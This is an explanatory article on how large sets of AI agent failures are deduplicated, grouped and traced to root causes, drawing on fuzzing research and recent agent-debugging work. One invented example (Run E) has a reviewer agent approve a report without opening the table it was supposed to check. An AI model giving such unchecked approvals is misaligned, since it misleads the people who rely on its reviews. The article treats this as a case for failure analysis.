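# How large sets of AI agent failures are grouped and traced to root causes

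## Agent failures and why searches find so many of them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. At each step it might open a file, run a command or query a database, then use the result to choose its next action. Developers test agents on large collections of tasks, and increasingly they also use programs to generate new tasks that an agent is likely to fail. Both practices produce many logs. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 52,168 runs for a single comparison of agents.

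There are too many logs for anyone to read them all, and many of the failures in them are repeats. Analysts therefore try to reduce the failures to a list of distinct causes. They discard repeats, trace each remaining failure to its cause, and group those with the same cause. The agent may have far fewer distinct problems than failed runs.

### What a run consists of

A model acts on files and websites through the software around it, called the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by three procedures: one builds the text the model sees, one executes the model's actions and collects the results, and one decides when to stop. The harness can affect performance considerably. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's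 own harness, Claude Code. So "agent" here means a model together with its harness, and a failure is attributed to the pair until someone shows otherwise.

In each run, the agent receives a task, then loops through reasoning about what to do, issuing a tool call and observing the result until the task is done (*SkVM*, 2026). The trajectory is the ordered record of the run, and a step is one action or message in it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as *z* = (*o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *o*₀ is what the agent sees at the start, each *a* is an action and the *o* after it is the resulting observation.

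In a short invented trajectory, an agent is asked to put last year's total sales in a file named report.md. It lists the folder and finds sales.csv, a plain-text table. It opens the table, runs a small script to get the total, then writes a message stating the total and stops. With only four steps to read, it is easy to see that the agent never created report.md. Real records are much harder to read. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), or roughly two novels.

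After the run, a checker decides whether it succeeded. The checker may be a program that looks for report.md and compares the number inside with the right one, or another language model acting as judge. From here on, a "failure" is a run that the checker marks as unsuccessful, so the label depends on the checker as well as the agent. Anthropic describes a run that failed the evaluation as written even though the agent had found a better solution for the user. (Its engineers call the checker a "grader" and the trajectory a "transcript".) Zhang and colleagues record separately whether a run ended normally and whether it solved the task, because an agent can end a run normally without solving the task, or earn credit on a run that ended abnormally.

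Not everybody counts runs, either. The 1,244 "failures" in *ProbeAgent* are diagnosed errors, and one unsuccessful run can contribute several of them.

### Four runs and one missing report

We can compare the sales run, which we'll call Run A, with three more invented runs. All four tasks require a report, but none of the runs delivers one.

| Run | What the trajectory shows | Why there is no report |
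|---|---|---|
| A | The agent analyses a CSV file, states the total and stops | It never tried to save the result |
| B | The agent queries a database, states the answer and stops | It never tried to save the result |
| C | The agent computes the result and tries to save it; the sandbox, the sealed-off computer it works in, refuses | The sandbox blocked the write |
| D | The agent is still computing when time runs out | The computation did not fit into the time allowed |

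Huang, Ma and colleagues make the same point with the example of a missing file. An agent that skips a CSV export after a data analysis can be making the same error as one that skips a JSON export after a database query, but a file that is missing because the write failed needs a different correction.

The symptom is what is visible at the end of a run, here the missing file. All four runs have the same symptom, so a program that sorted failures by the checker's message would group them together.

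An error is something the agent did wrong or left out. In Runs A and B, the agent made the same error of stopping after the computation without writing the file. A trajectory can also contain errors that don't affect the outcome. If the agent in Run A had first opened the wrong year's table, noticed, and gone back, correcting that error would still have left the user without a report. The root cause is the error or defect whose correction would have prevented the failure, which in Run A is not saving the file.

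Run C has a root cause and, as far as the table goes, no agent error at all. The task required a file and the sandbox would not accept one. Raj and colleagues assign each fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader, because a different repair follows from each. Model failures inform further training, harness failures guide harness design, and faults in the environment or the grader call for repairing the benchmark. Retraining the agent because of Run C would be wasted effort. (Unless the instructions had named another folder where the agent could write, and it ignored them. Details like that are why somebody, or something, has to read the log.)

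Run D is hard to classify because the agent may have chosen a needlessly slow method, or it may be that no agent could have finished in time. One way to find out is to check whether the task has a solution at all. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) does this with a separate planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task. The planner also has a time limit, 30 minutes, and the study counts its timeouts separately from the cases it found infeasible. So even this check can leave a case like Run D unresolved.

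A weakness, the most important notion for counting, is an agent's tendency to make the same error whenever a stated condition holds, across different tasks. Runs A and B suggest that when a task asks for a file at the end of a computation, this agent does the computation but doesn't save the file. The error persisted even though the two runs used different data sources. Two runs are still weak evidence, because an agent that saves its work nine times out of ten would also eventually produce two such failures. Whether to call that a weakness depends on how often the error recurs. Run C gives no evidence about the agent's tendencies, and Run D is undecided. Between them, the four failures have one symptom, three root causes and perhaps one weakness.

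### How a search piles up near-copies

An automated search can produce hundreds of failed runs, too many to sort easily by hand. It starts from a task, changes the data, file format, wording or tools, runs the agent on the result, and uses the checker's verdict to choose what to change next. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) gives a clear example of this loop from a neighbouring field. It tests models that describe what a camera sees inside a car, and represents each scene as a list of settings, such as whether the seat belt is on, the lighting, and the position of the luggage. The search begins with random scenes and scores the model's answers. It then favours the scenes the model got most wrong, changes some of their settings or combines two scenes, and repeats the process. It reaches a failure rate up to ten times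 that of random testing.

A search can also find nearly the same failure repeatedly. Sorokin and Friedl point out that two failing scenes may differ only by a slight rotation of a piece of luggage. Their program replaces exact duplicates of earlier scenes, but a suitcase turned by a few degrees counts as a new scene, so they also reward the search for producing scenes unlike the earlier ones.

Cases similar to a failing case often fail too, a pattern software testers have studied in ordinary programs. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports that inputs that cause failures often cluster into contiguous regions, and *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) adds that compact blocks and long strips of failing inputs are more common than isolated points. For example, if a program mishandles negative amounts, then −5, −6 and −7 all fail. Similarly, an agent that forgets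 the file whenever it treats the computation as the end of the job will still forget it when the sales figures are replaced with rainfall figures. The analogy is looser for agents, though, because there is no clear way to measure the distance between tasks, and the same agent may pass and fail the same task on different attempts.

The search's selection rule makes the clustering worse. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that finds questions language models answer wrongly. It arranges its test cases in a tree and grows new cases from old ones. To choose a branch, it takes the failure rate of the tests grown from that branch and adds a bonus, which is larger for branches it has rarely visited. The bonus is β·√(ln *N* / *n*), where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and β sets how much weight exploration gets.

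In an invented example, β is 1 and a parent has two branches with ten tests each. Eight of the unit conversion tests failed, and one of the calendar date tests did. Both branches get a bonus of about 0.55, so unit conversion scores 1.35 and dates 0.65. If unit conversion keeps failing at the same rate, the rule sends roughly 600 more tests there before it tests dates again. That works well for someone who wants to find failures, but most of the 600 tests are wasted if the goal is to learn how many different things are wrong.

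To account for this, Huang, Jiang and colleagues built a system that switches between a "Micro" mode, which makes small variations on a known case, and a "Macro" mode, which looks for topics it has not covered. They also propose an objective that limits the credit for repeats. A search's score is the total number of failures it finds, counting only up to a fixed number from each failure mode. With a cap of five, 60 variations on the unit-conversion error count the same as five. Some repetition is still useful, since a single failure doesn't show whether the error recurs. They concede that this objective is hard to optimise directly, and use it to guide the design.

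A search can find many crashes that repeat a few patterns. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to provoke collisions with a self-driving controller, then replayed its manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds to find more crashes. After they removed highly similar crashes, about 200 remained for each controller, and these fell into about 12 patterns. A pattern here is a similar sequence of events before the crash, such as cutting in and then braking. Two crashes with the same pattern could still have different causes, so the number of patterns isn't a count of weaknesses, and neither is the number of crashes. These figures come from driving controllers, not language-model agents.

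### What depends on the count

Suppose a search on the report-writing agent ends with 100 failures, and 60 of them look like Runs A and B. A developer may be right to fix the missing save first, since one change might clear all 60. But that number partly depends on how long the search stayed near Run A after finding it, so it doesn't measure how often users will lose a report. Estimating that would require a sample of tasks that resembles real use. Meanwhile, the failures that look like Run C might disappear once someone corrects a single permission in the sandbox, and until then they will inflate every count.

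Comparisons between agents are distorted even more. Suppose one agent has 60 failures from a single weakness and a rival has 20 failures from a dozen weaknesses. The rival has fewer failures but more weaknesses. Neither count allows a fair comparison if each agent had its own search, because each search followed its own early finds in a different direction and one may have run longer. Huang, Ma and colleagues warn that their own figures for each agent "describe adaptive discovery campaigns, not matched comparisons". A fair comparison requires running both agents on the same tasks, the same number of times.

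When deciding whether to stop a search, it is sensible to track the number of *new* weaknesses found per hundred runs, since a search can keep finding failures that are all versions of Run A. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) plots a similar measure for agents that store information between conversations. When the researchers varied only the user's question, the number of unique failures rose quickly and then tended to level off early. When they changed what the agent had stored, the number rose more slowly at first but came to include failures that new questions could not reach. A flat curve may therefore mean only that one way of varying the tests has stopped finding new weaknesses.

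In 8,000 test executions on one benchmark, the full method found between 45 and 73 unique failures on average, depending on the memory system. These totals also depend on when two failures count as the same, and Meng and colleagues give no rule for that. If the rule requires too close a match, a turned suitcase counts as a new failure and the curve keeps climbing until the budget runs out. A rule that is too loose would merge Runs A and C, and the search would stop too soon.

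Analysts therefore first confirm that each fault is real and not a defect in the test. Otherwise, Run C would be recorded as a flaw in the agent. They then attribute each confirmed failure to a cause, group the failures whose causes match, and only then count the groups.

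## When two failures are the same, and what grouping by appearance gets wrong

Grouping failures by cause requires a rule for when two failures are the same. Analysts use at least four rules, often without stating which. They may treat two failures as the same if they share a symptom, a place in the run, a mechanism or a fix. Runs A to D all ended without a report, but how they are grouped depends on the rule.

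### Four criteria of sameness

Under the symptom criterion, two failures are the same if they look alike at the end, so all four runs go in one group. This takes almost no work, because the checker has already recorded the symptom. But a developer can't tell from that group whether to change the agent or the sandbox.

The place criterion groups runs by where they went wrong. Runs A, B and C went wrong between the computation and delivery of the file, and Run D went wrong during the computation, so they form two groups. Comparing step numbers instead could separate Runs A and B, which have the same error. Run A ended at its fourth step, but if the agent in Run B needed two extra queries to find the right table, Run B ended at its sixth.

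The mechanism criterion groups failures by how they came about. Runs A and B belong together because the agent forgot to save in both. The blocked write in Run C and the timeout in Run D each form their own group, which makes three groups in total, provided everyone describes mechanisms at the same level of detail. Under the looser description "the agent stopped too early", Runs A and B would share a group with a run in which the agent forgot to check its arithmetic.

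Under the fix criterion, two failures are the same if one change prevents both. Adding an instruction to save the report before finishing should fix Runs A and B. Run C needs a permission, and Run D may need more time. These fixes also give three groups, but different fixes would group the runs differently. If the harness saved the agent's last message as report.md from outside the sandbox, Runs A and B would pass, and so would Run C as long as the agent stated its result. A reminder in the CSV tool's documentation would help only Run A.

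| Criterion | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Same symptom | A, B, C and D together | 1 |
| Same place, by stage of the task | A, B and C; D | 2 |
| Same mechanism | A and B; C; D | 3 |
| Same fix, with an instruction, a permission and more time | A and B; C; D | 3 |
| Same fix, if the harness saves the last message | A, B and C; D | 2 |

The mechanism criterion is the closest fit for counting weaknesses, but the fix criterion has the practical advantage that nobody has to agree on an explanation. A developer makes the change, reruns the tasks and sees which failures disappear.

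### When one repair removes many failures

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out the fix criterion for ordinary programs: two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if the same patch stops both crashes. They require the patch to be suitably "minimal", because otherwise a developer could replace the whole program with a better one and conclude that the old one had contained a single bug.

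If failures share a weakness whenever a single fix removes them all, the number of weaknesses depends on the fix. Suppose a developer has 60 failures, of which 25 are missing saves, 20 are misread dates and 15 are queries to the wrong table. If retraining the model on corrected versions of all 60 removes all three kinds of error, the failures share one weakness under this criterion, read literally. If the developer instead adds a sentence about saving files to the prompt and only the 25 missing saves disappear, the same 60 failures contain at least two weaknesses.

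Klees and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when one of the patches they studied had imported a batch of changes from another copy of the code. They looked up the individual changes and split the patch into five separate fixes. Retraining adjusts a great many of the model's internal numbers at once, so there is no list of separate fixes to look up. A developer could approximate the split by training several copies of the model, each on one kind of corrected example. If the copy trained only on corrected examples of missing saves still misreads dates, the two errors are separable. If it also stops misreading dates, the errors may have had a common source, or the extra training may have made the agent more careful in general. The developer can't tell which from this experiment alone.

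It therefore makes sense to group failures by the narrowest change that fixes them, and to state whether that change was to the prompt, the harness or the model. Each rerun needs repeating, because an agent that sometimes passes without the change can make a useless change look like a fix.

Fixes can also be too narrow. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2021) describes a font program in which six similarly named functions had the same faulty length check. The developer fixed five of them, then the forgotten sixth ten days later, but the check was still incomplete until a third patch. Counting patches gives three bugs, but *Igor* argues that there was only one because all three patches addressed the same faulty condition.

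### How software testers miscounted crashes

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many random or slightly altered inputs and keeps the ones that crash it. An overnight run can leave thousands of crashing inputs, most of them repeats. Testers can't wait for patches before deciding which ones to look at, so they adopted automatic rules based on what a crash looks like. Two of these rules became standard, and both are versions of the place criterion.

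A coverage profile is the set of jumps a run made from one block of the program's code to another. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, labels a crash "unique" if the run made a jump that no earlier crash had made, or left out a jump that all earlier crashes had made. Klees and colleagues show how this can overcount bugs. In their example, a program takes one branch if the input begins with "a" and another if it doesn't, but both lead to a function that always crashes. AFL records two unique crashes for this single bug.

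A program keeps a list, called the stack, of functions that have started but not finished. When the program crashes, stack hashing takes the most recent few names on the list, usually three to five, and condenses them into a short code. Two crashes with the same code count as the same bug.

The result depends on how many function names the rule uses, and the crash itself doesn't show how many is right. In another example from Klees and colleagues, the functions f and g both call a function named format, which corrupts a piece of text. It passes the text to prepare, which passes it to output, where the program crashes. With three names, the right number here, every crash gives the list format, prepare, output, and the rule correctly counts one bug. With five names, the list also includes f or g, so the rule counts the same bug as two. If a second faulty function also corrupts text before passing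 it to prepare, a rule that uses only two names counts two different bugs as one.

### Nine patches for 57,142 crashes

To find out how wrong these rules are in practice, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that translates the encoded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones. Developers had since spent years fixing the tool, so the researchers could check the rules against those fixes. They built 812 successive versions and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on each, noting when each input stopped causing a crash.

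A memory error doesn't always crash a program, so an unrelated change could have hidden a bug without fixing it. To guard against this, the team added software that reports memory errors even when the program keeps running. They also read every patch that had stopped an input from causing a failure, to check that it fixed only one bug.

Nine fixes accounted for almost all of the inputs. Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version, and four stopped crashing after changes that the team couldn't connect to any bug. AFL's rule had counted each of the 57,142 inputs as unique within its trial, which overstates the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashes did much better, but they still produced 595 codes for the nine bugs, about 66 times too many.

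The errors varied widely from bug to bug. One bug had 31,103 crashing inputs and 362 different stack hashes, while another had 568 inputs and a single hash, which is the intended result. About 16% of hashes were too coarse and matched crashes from more than one bug. The rarest bug had only two inputs, and both of their hashes also matched other bugs, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have discarded all evidence of it.

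Three of the nine bugs produced 98% of the inputs. Every 24-hour trial found those three, but none found all nine. The number of crashes in a trial was therefore a poor indicator of the number of bugs, which matters when testers compare tools. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL did, a highly statistically significant difference. The difference in actual bugs was small and fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.066).

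This experiment covered a single program, but a later one had a similar result. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reran tests of MemLock, a fuzzer built to find inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On three programs, MemLock found significantly more unique crashes than AFL, but only three bugs to AFL's four. MemLock favours inputs that create deep stacks of function calls, and the researchers suspect that this produces many "unique" crashes from each bug. They recommend comparing fuzzers on known bugs instead of unique crashes.

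Crash signatures are still used because tracing causes by hand takes a lot of work. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score language models on finding bugs in open-source software. Each signature combines the type of fault with up to three function names, and a crash counts only if three repeat executions give the same signature. Some inputs fail this test because a runaway chain of calls stops at a different point each time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one defect can yield several signatures. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 on one task, which could come from 11 bugs or from one. To limit overcounting, the benchmark counts at most three signatures per task.

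### A simple rule that does fairly well

Syzbot, a Google system that continuously tests the Linux kernel, has used an even simpler rule. It puts two crash reports under one title if the crashes are of the same type and occurred in the same function. In *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2022), Mu, Wu and colleagues checked this rule against the patches that developers had written. They collected 3.24 million crash reports about bugs fixed by November 2020. The rule had grouped these under 2,526 titles, but according to the patches, there were only 1,686 bugs.

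The rule removed nearly all the repetition but left an overcount of about 50%. That is far better than the results for cxxfilt, although the two studies can't be compared directly. Because 47% of the titles still shared a bug with at least one other title, different analysts could work on the same bug without knowing it.

Mu and colleagues studied a sample of the duplicated bugs to learn why the rule had split them. In about half of the cases, different inputs had reached the faulty code by different routes and crashed in different functions. In others, the timing of parallel processes or the contents of nearby memory changed how the error appeared. The work took five specialists about 2,400 hours. They also found five bugs whose records named the wrong patch, so even grouping by fixes needs some checking.

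An undetected duplicate can lead to a wrong repair. One kernel bug was first reported as a program reading past the end of a block of memory, so the maintainers limited how much it could read. A later report showed that the program was using memory it had already released. A smaller object had since taken that space, which made the error look like an overlong read. The maintainers would have had a better chance of finding the real cause the first time if they had had both reports.

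### Removing irrelevant behaviour before comparing

Jiang and colleagues designed Igor around the observation that a crashing input usually makes a program run a lot of code unrelated to the crash. For example, an image converter might read a damaged file's colour table and caption before it reaches the faulty code. Two files that trigger the same bug can therefore produce very different traces (records of the code that ran).

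Igor first shrinks the traces. Its fuzzer alters a crashing input and keeps the new version if the program still crashes but no longer makes some jump, or makes the same jumps fewer times. An ordinary fuzzer instead keeps altered inputs that reach new code. Among the versions that still crash at the same place, Igor selects the one that produces the fewest distinct jumps. Fifteen minutes per input was usually enough.

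Igor then turns each shortened trace into a graph, with blocks of code as points and jumps as lines between them, so a loop that ran five times looks the same as one that ran 500 times. It measures how similar the graphs are by comparing each point and its neighbors, and sorts the crashes into clusters. Because the number of bugs is unknown, Igor tries every number of clusters from 2 to 16 and keeps the one that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

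The test collection held more than 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 known bugs in ten programs. Processing them all would have taken too long, so Igor grouped a varied sample of 5,531 into 48 clusters. Shrinking improved the clustering. On one program, for example, 842 inputs from four bugs formed nine clusters before shrinking and four afterwards.

Igor's total of 48 clusters for 39 bugs reflects both overcounting and undercounting. It split the eight bugs of one program into 14 clusters and put the three bugs of another into two. Rare bugs were especially easy to miss. When one bug had only three crashing inputs, Igor merged it with a different bug. It gave the bug its own cluster after the team generated more variants, bringing the number of crashing inputs to 50.

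More recently, *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graphs with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. GPTrace embeds the stack and error report of each crash and groups crashes whose numbers are close together. In tests on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, Herter and colleagues report that it grouped crashes better than Igor did, using information that is easier to collect.

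When several groupings look about equally good, GPTrace chooses the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that if two bugs share a group and a developer fixes one, the other will probably turn up again in the next round of fuzzing. Mu and colleagues make the same argument about Syzbot, so they studied only split bugs, not merged ones. The argument depends on there being a next round, and a one-off evaluation of an agent doesn't have one, so a weakness merged into another group isn't counted.

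### Pairwise precision and recall

A total such as "48 clusters for 39 bugs" doesn't show how many failures are in the wrong group. Checking pairs of failures is one way to measure this. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs placed in the same group that have the same cause, so it falls when a method over-merges. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs with the same cause that the method placed in the same group, so it falls when a method over-splits.

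Suppose ten failures have three causes. Cause A produced five of them, B three and C two. A signature sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Causes of the failures in it | Pairs in the group | Pairs with the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A, A | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | A, B, B, B | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | C | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 0 | 0 |

The signature put 12 pairs of failures together, and 9 of them belong together, so precision is 9/12, or 0.75. A correct grouping would have 14 pairs: 10 from A, 3 from B and 1 from C. The signature found 9 of those, so recall is 9/14, or about 0.64. The number of groups, four, is off by only one, even though a quarter of the pairings are wrong and more than a third of the correct ones are missing.

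A method can produce the right number of groups and still group the failures badly. Suppose another method produces three groups, containing A, A, B and C; A, A and B; and A, B and C. Three is the correct number, but only 2 of the 12 pairs within these groups share a cause. Precision drops to 0.17 and recall to 0.14.

Deduplication keeps one failure from each group, so a single misplaced failure can leave a root cause unrepresented. An analyst who picks at random from the second group in the table has a one in four chance of picking the misplaced A. The four representatives would then be A, A, C and C, with no example of B.

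Pairwise scores give disproportionate weight to large groups, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. In the cxxfilt data, the most common bug accounts for about 484 million pairs and the rarest for one. A method could lose the rarest bug with no visible change in either score, so it helps to also report how many causes are missing from the representatives. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Jiang and colleagues, for example, report purity, the share of failures that belong to the most common cause in their group, and by that measure the four-group example scores 0.9.

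### Ranking varied failures first

An analyst who has time to read only 15 failures may not need groups. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) proposed sorting the failures so that different bugs come up early. Its method, furthest point first, starts a list with one failure, then repeatedly adds the remaining failure that differs most from its closest match on the list.

If failures were points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 20, and the list began with 0, it would continue with 20 and then 9. The points at 1 and 2 would come last because they are close to 0. For real failures, a good measure of distance was the number of single-character edits needed to turn one test into another, combined with the same count for the error messages.

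In the ranked list of tests that broke SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, the first 15 revealed 11 different bugs. Fifteen tests picked at random would have revealed about five. Chen and colleagues also tried clustering the tests and choosing one from each cluster, which worked less well. *Fuzzers Need Taming*, a blog post about the project, adds that clustering software may obscure outliers, which are likely to be the interesting failures because a few bugs cause most of the failures.

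The ranking was hardly better than chance unless another program first cut each test down to the part that triggered a failure. For SpiderMonkey, this reduced the average test from over 100,000 characters to 68. But 23% of the shortened SpiderMonkey tests triggered a different bug from the original. An analyst who trims agent logs or tasks before comparing them would have to check for the same problem.

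Chen and colleagues studied bugs in GCC, a program that translates C code into a form computers can run. Some bugs made GCC crash with an error message, and others made it silently produce a wrong translation. Ranking helped a developer find the crash bugs 32 times faster than random order, but the silent bugs only 2.6 times faster. A silent bug leaves no message to compare, and the wrong result may appear long after the original mistake.

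### Agent logs

The last few steps in an agent's log are its closest equivalent to a stack. A signature could list the tools the agent used in the final three steps, but it would have the same problem as the stack hash. Run A ends by opening a table, running a script and writing a message, while Run B ends with two database queries and a message, so the signature would separate them. Using only the final step would group them together, but it would also match almost every successful run, since those end with a message too.

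Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system for sorting agent logs on a much larger scale. Taxi, which dates from November 2026, groups individual steps rather than whole runs. It arranges the groups in a tree, and a user can then look up which runs contain which kinds of step. It offers three ways to assign a step to a group:

| Method | Cost per step | If the categories change | Steps covered | What decides the group |
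|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap to redo | All | Similarity to other steps |
| Regular expression | None | Cheap to redo | Only those that match | Exact wording |
| Decision model | Medium | The model must run again | All | A written definition |

With embeddings, Taxi computes the numbers for each step once, sorts the steps into clusters, and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. A regular expression is a search pattern, such as "permission denied" followed by any file name. It works well on logs because agents and tools repeat phrases. A decision model is a language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability instead of writing text. It can match a step to a definition such as "gives up after an error", however the agent words it. Dar describes the decision model method as experimental. Having an ordinary language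 model read every step would also work but would be expensive.

The same tree can use more than one of these methods. For example, a search pattern might first select all steps that mention a failed command, so that the decision model examines only those.

Dar describes a cluster of almost identical authentication errors from many unrelated runs, all naming the same outside service. Somebody had revoked the token that the agents used to log in. Without the cluster, engineers might have investigated each run separately. In this case, the symptom leads almost directly to the cause, and one new token would fix every run.

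Another cluster contained searches that had returned nothing. Users found that a search tool was wrongly reporting no matches for valid search patterns. The agents often tried something else and finished the task anyway, so a list of failed runs would have missed the problem. Grouping by appearance showed suspiciously many empty results, but the log of a broken search looks just like the log of a search that correctly finds nothing, so somebody still had to test the tool to learn the cause.

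These are anecdotes from users, and Dar gives no precision or recall for the groups, but they suggest that grouping by appearance is useful for tool errors. A tool produces its error message in nearly the same words each time, whatever task the agent is working on, which makes Run C easy to find. If the sandbox refuses 40 files in 40 different runs, nearly the same refusal appears in all 40 logs.

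Runs A and B leave nothing comparable, because the error is a step the agent didn't take, and a missing step has no text to embed or search. The last message in Run A states the correct total and could have come from a successful run. The log does contain a lot of text about sales figures and CSV files, so an embedding could easily place Run A with other sales tasks and Run B with other database tasks.

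Dar found this kind of sorting in 10,515 runs in which agents checked code for security flaws. Clusters based on embeddings mostly reflected the code's subject, such as web forms or database queries, while groups based on search patterns reflected what the agent was doing, such as looking for protections or recovering from an error. The second kind of group is more useful for counting weaknesses, since a weakness should persist when the subject changes.

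Search patterns can detect an omission if someone already knows what should be there. Taxi lets users define a check that fails every run in which the agent never called a required tool. A similar check that fails runs with no attempt to write a file would flag Runs A and B but not Run C, where the agent tried. It would also flag every run in which the user only wanted an answer on the screen, unless someone first restricted it to tasks that ask for a file.

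Such a check finds only the omissions its author thought of. If an agent fails because it never confirmed which year the user meant, someone has to read a log and work out what the agent should have done before any pattern can catch the failure. One alternative is to have a language model explain each failure and then group the explanations, since an explanation can at least mention a missing step. For Run A, the explanation would have to identify the point at which the agent should have saved the file.

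## What it means for one step to cause a failure

A failed run usually contains several mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 381 errors in 50 failed runs, about 7.6 per run, and the agents later repaired more than half of them. To trace a failure to one step, an analyst must choose among the candidates. Researchers call the chosen step the decisive step, but they use at least three definitions of it, which can point to different steps in the same run and therefore to different agents.

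### Three definitions

The most common definition looks for the correction that would have saved the run. It comes from Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Take a failed run, keep everything before step *t*, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, and let the run continue from there. If it now succeeds, step *t* contains a decisive error. Several steps may pass this test, and the decisive step is the earliest of them. In slightly simplified notation, *ReCast* (2026) writes this as

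*d* = min { *t* : *S*(*R*(*t*)) = 1 }

where *R*(*t*) is the run after the correction at step *t*, and *S* is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Call this the correction definition.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs. If *P*(*t*) is the first *t* steps of a run, failure is inevitable at step *t* when every feasible way of continuing from *P*(*t*) ends in failure. The decisive step is the earliest step where this is true:

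*d* = min { *t* : *S*(*P*(*t*) + *c*) = 0 for every feasible continuation *c* }

Under the inevitability definition, if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the decisive step is the one where that agent misses it, because until then the team could still have recovered.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the recovery definition, which has no formula and identifies the cause as "the first unrecoverable failure by any agent". A failure here is any point where an agent makes no progress towards the right outcome, such as an invalid tool call, so one run can contain many. Annotators first mark every failure, including those the agent recovers from. They then work backward from the end of the run to find the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

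Under all three definitions, the responsible agent is the one that acted at the decisive step. When there is only one agent, Chen and colleagues assign responsibility to a part of the system, such as its planning or tool-use module.

Terminology varies between papers. *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses "decisive error" for a mistake that the agent may still correct, and "lock-in" for the later point at which the failure is fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels an "origin" step, the earliest step where the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step without contradiction.

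### An error that someone could have caught

In Run E, another invented run, a team of agents writes the sales report. At step 3, an analyst agent copies the total from the table as 418,000 instead of 481,000. At step 7, a reviewer agent, whose job is to compare the report with the table, approves the report without opening the table. At step 8, a simple program publishes the report, and the checker rejects the wrong total.

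Correcting the analyst at step 3 or the reviewer at step 7 would have saved Run E, so both steps pass the correction test. Step 3 came first, so the analyst is responsible. Under the inevitability definition, step 7 is decisive and the reviewer is responsible, because the team could still have succeeded until the reviewer approved the report.

The recovery definition could give either step 3 or step 7. An annotator working backward would arrive at step 3, because nobody recovered from the error made there. But the error was still recoverable until step 7, so step 7 better fits the word "unrecoverable". Barke and colleagues also built an automated judge to find the first step whose correction would plausibly have changed the outcome. This criterion is close to the correction definition and again gives step 3.

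*HPFA* (2026) defends choosing the earliest step as the cause. If several steps could be repaired, it treats the later ones as consequences of the first. That works when an agent reads a wrong number and then uses it in three calculations, but it doesn't fit Run E, where the reviewer would have approved the report unread even if the total had been right. Run E therefore shows two possible weaknesses, and a single label can record only one of them. A developer who follows that label might improve the analyst's copying but leave the reviewer unchanged.

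When one agent gives another an instruction that contains an error, and the recipient carries it out without fixing the error, *LongRCA Bench* (2026) treats the step that gave the instruction as the root. The recipient's step counts as the root only if the recipient introduces an error of its own. The benchmark labels the responsible role separately from the step, so the responsible agent can differ from the one that produced the step.

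*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) finds a median gap of six steps between the error and the point of no return in 47 failed coding runs. In 35 of the runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first change to the code. It was usually an ordinary file read, after which the agent presumably drew the wrong conclusion. Judges who labelled the same kind of runs were much more likely to choose a change to the code, where the wrong idea becomes visible.

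### Two errors that each suffice

In Run F, a single agent has to report last year's total sales and the number of customers, and the checker requires both figures to be right. At step 3, the agent adds up the wrong year's sales. At step 8, it makes an unrelated error by counting returning customers twice. It submits the report at step 9.

Correcting only step 3 leaves the wrong number of customers, and correcting only step 8 leaves the wrong total. No single correction fixes the failure, so no step is decisive under the correction definition. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) allows for this by stating that the decisive step exists only if at least one correction works.

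This result assumes that the same agent continues after the correction and makes its usual mistakes, as *Who Broke the System?* specifies. Qi and colleagues' definition instead lets the rest of the run "unfold correctly" after the change. That assumption removes the error at step 8, so step 3 becomes decisive. But it would also make almost any early mistake decisive, even one that the agent noticed and fixed a moment later, because the run would succeed if that mistake were corrected and every later step were correct. Qi and colleagues avoid this by telling their annotators to ignore mistakes that the agent later repaired.

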